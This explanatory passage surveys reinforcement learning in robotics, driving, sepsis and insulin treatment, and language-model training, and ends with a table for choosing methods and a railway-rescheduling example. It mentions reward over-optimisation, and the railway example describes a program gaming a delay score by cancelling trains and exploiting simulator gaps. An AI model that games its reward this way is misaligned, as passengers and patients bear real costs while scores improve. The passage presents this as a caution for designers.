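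Developers therefore start with demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of this kind of robot model, describes supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default. One improved fine-tuning recipe raised a model's average score on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, from 76.5% to 97.1%. According to the survey, reinforcement learning from real use has only recently become practical at scale.

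The survey's main example is *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), in which the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The company pretrained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task. After that, the robots practised by themselves. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over to correct a mistake, much as in DAgger.

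The reward was nearly the same for every task:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{on every other step} \end{cases}$$

The reward of −1 per step favours speed, as it did in the maze. The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large, so failing early never scores better than succeeding slowly. A value function learns to predict the return from each moment. For a successful attempt, that return is minus the number of steps left. If a robot drops a sleeve and the predicted time to finish rises from 40 seconds to 60, the action that dropped it has a negative advantage.

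Amin and colleagues trained the policy by supervised learning on all the recorded actions, good and bad, instead of feeding these advantages into a policy gradient. Each action was labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy received the label as an extra input. When the policy runs on the robot, it always receives the positive label, so it can learn from a failed attempt without copying it. They call the whole method RECAP.

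On the two hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except varied laundry. One policy made espresso for 13 hours straight. A stricter test required a shirt to end up with its collar facing up. Two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections brought the success rate on that test to 97%.

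PPO did much worse on the same data, but this doesn't show that it would do worse with fresh attempts. PPO is designed to learn from attempts by the current policy, and these data also came from people and older policies. Amin and colleagues' method still depends on people to label attempts, reset the scene and step in. They describe its exploration as largely greedy, which they consider reasonable because the imitated policy already behaves sensibly.

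Other teams report similar gains on real robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning raised average success on four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The increase was largest on a task with a cup, from 33.3% to 83.3%, and smallest on one with a toy duck, which the robot already completed 95% of the time. A stronger imitation-trained model from Physical Intelligence reached 61.4% in the same tests, so better imitation might have achieved part of the gain. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model estimates the robot's progress and uses the estimate as a less sparse reward. Success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

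Driving has even better demonstrations, since millions of people drive every day, but a failure on the road can kill someone. Developers therefore confine trial and error to simulators. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from Waymo and Google, combined more than 100,000 miles of human driving data with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Imitation alone did well in ordinary traffic, but adding the reward reduced failures in the most difficult scenarios by over 38%.

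*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), from Apple, went further and used no human driving data. Its policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself, then beat earlier systems on three benchmarks. These tests were also simulated, so the results depend on how realistically the software models other drivers and the road.

### Medicine

Doctors cannot let an algorithm try treatments at random on patients, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which trains on records of past treatment. It has to estimate what would have happened if doctors had decided differently, and in medicine those estimates can easily be wrong.

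The most serious problem is confounding, which arises when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a drug might lower the death rate from 60% to 50% in severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% in mild cases. Doctors give it to 900 of 1,000 severe patients and 100 of 1,000 mild ones.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 1,000 | 455 | 45.5% |
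| Did not receive it | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The drug helps everyone, but an agent that has no data on how ill each patient is would learn to withhold it. Adding severity to the state solves the problem in this example. In real hospitals, doctors also respond to things that nobody records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that these models assume no such hidden factors exist, which is rarely true.

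Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is the best-known test case. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained an agent on intensive care records to recommend doses of both (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). It sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The team estimated that the agent's policy had a higher expected reward than the doctors'.

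Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the same results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They then rebuilt the system and looked at individual patients, including one whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the agent recommended nothing. They did not have the original code, and used sicker patients and one-hour steps, so the original agent might have treated this patient differently. But the no-drug result came from the original evaluation, so it casts doubt on every other score in that evaluation.

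They also blamed the reward. Vasopressors change blood pressure almost at once, but the reward depended only on whether the patient survived 90 days, so the agent had no direct way to learn that effect. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave further details of their methods and maintained that the system could make useful recommendations.

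Three members of the original team had meanwhile helped to write *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which explains how such evaluations fail. The researchers trained their own sepsis policy on 19,275 patients and evaluated it by importance sampling, the method used to assess advertisements for the two banks. If a policy always picks one treatment per state, this method counts only the patients whose doctors made the same choice as the policy every time. A policy that agreed with the doctors on 70% of decisions would match all 13 decisions of an average stay in only about 1% of cases.

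On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the learned policy's score, and they had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of 13. A policy of never treating anyone was scored only on patients who had needed neither treatment. These patients were healthier to begin with, so never treating looked better than every other policy on one of the standard estimates.

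The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm therefore recommended an option that had no bad results because doctors had hardly ever tried it. The policies were also sensitive to small technical choices. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from a different random start, the new policy matched the old one on only 26% of treatments.

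Later work has corrected some of these weaknesses. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) considered only whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving another drug. Their reward was less sparse because it combined survival with hourly changes in blood pressure and other measurements. They trained the model on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. When a doctor's decision matched the model's, the odds of death were 19% lower.

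That evidence is stronger than the earlier work offered, but it doesn't prove that the rule saves lives. An unrecorded factor that raised both the risk of death and the likelihood of departing from the rule by about 46% could explain the whole result. The result also depended on choices about the reward. It lost statistical significance when every part of the reward had equal weight, when each step lasted two hours, and when the discount rate fell from 0.99 to 0.95, which cuts the weight of a death 48 hours ahead from 62% to 9%. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

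Such trials are scarce. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Only three had tested their models prospectively on people, and 45 used only old records. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (2026) recommends that a policy give no advice where the records contain too few similar decisions, and that researchers report how many patients each estimate is effectively based on. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026), the researchers regard their policy as a source of hypotheses to test, not a rule for treating patients.

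Diabetes is more promising, since blood sugar can provide a reward several times a day. One of the three prospective studies concerned insulin. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) showed that randomised trials are also feasible, in hospital patients. Consultant360's *AI-Based Insulin Decision System Matches Physician-Guided Therapy for Type 2 Diabetes* reports that the AI system controlled blood sugar no worse than senior specialists, without more adverse events. Because the trial compared an AI system with doctors and did not compare training methods, it is evidence about how to test such systems rather than about reward learning.

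### Language models

Reinforcement learning used to be a small final step in building a language model. Lambert compares the graphics processor (GPU) time spent on each stage for three models.

| Model | Pretraining, million GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, million GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
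| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11, estimated | about 0.44 | about 4 times |

Reflection AI's Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Reinforcement learning's share of GPU-hours is somewhat larger than its share of the actual calculations, because the model spends much of that time generating attempts, which uses the processors less fully than pretraining does. But this difference is too small to explain the change since 2025.

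Tasks with checkable answers caused the shift. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from a reward model trained on people's preferences. Those preferences are expensive to collect, and the resulting reward is easy to over-optimise. In contrast, an answer key can grade a mathematics answer within seconds, and a set of tests can do the same for a program. Wrong attempts are mostly harmless if the developer isolates the model properly, and a pretrained model already solves some of the problems. Written demonstrations of long reasoning are scarce, and developers want models to go beyond them anyway.

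Microsoft AI (2026) writes that the earlier training stages of its model MAI-Thinking-1 provide knowledge and the ability to predict text, while reinforcement learning has to teach the model how to behave, handle long tasks and decide how much to think.

Language models still learn a lot without a reward, especially in pretraining. Most developers then fine-tune the model on written-out reasoning, which makes successes more common early in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, but used it mainly to produce training examples for R1. R1-Zero still began with a model pretrained on human text, so it was much less of a start from scratch than AlphaGo Zero. Developers also use preference methods such as DPO for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, and use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models.

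### Matching conditions to methods

| Conditions | Method to try first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable checks, harmless failures, some early successes | Reward from the start | Go, mathematics for a pretrained model |
| Reliable checks and harmless failures, but no early successes | Demonstrations, easier tasks or a teacher, then reward | Long tasks in a simulator |
| Good demonstrations, and matching them is enough | Behaviour cloning, plus expert corrections where possible | Routine work by a robot arm |
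| Good demonstrations, but the system must beat them, and attempts are expensive | Behaviour cloning, then reward from a few supervised attempts | Folding laundry, making espresso |
| No reliable check, but people can compare results | DPO, or a reward model with early stopping | Tone of a chatbot |
| An example of the finished result, but no way to score progress | Contrastive goal-reaching, in a simulator | Putting a peg in a hole |
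| A better model, or several specialists, already exist | On-policy distillation | Combining skills in one language model |
| Only old records, and experiments are dangerous | Small changes to current practice, then a controlled trial | Sepsis |

A railway company might want a program that reschedules trains after a breakdown. The company has ten years of its dispatchers' decisions and a simulator that takes seconds to calculate the resulting delays. The program can fail in the simulator as often as necessary, and the company wants shorter delays than its dispatchers achieve. Going by the table, the program should therefore learn to copy the dispatchers first, so that it starts with workable schedules, and then be trained by reward in the simulator.

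The company still has to choose the reward carefully. If the reward counts delays only on trains that run, cancelling a train that has 300 passengers and is 20 minutes late removes 6,000 passenger-minutes of delay from the score, while the passengers wait for the next train. Scoring each passenger's arrival time instead would count that wait. The company should also replay past breakdowns in the simulator to see whether it reproduces the delays that occurred, because the program will learn to exploit any difference. Dispatchers can then review the program's suggestions before trains follow them.

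Without the simulator, the company would face much the same problem as the sepsis researchers. Dispatchers cancel the most trains on the worst days, so the records would make cancellations look like a cause of long delays. But a poor timetable usually causes delays rather than deaths. The company could therefore choose at random the days on which dispatchers follow the new rule, which a hospital could do only in a formal trial.
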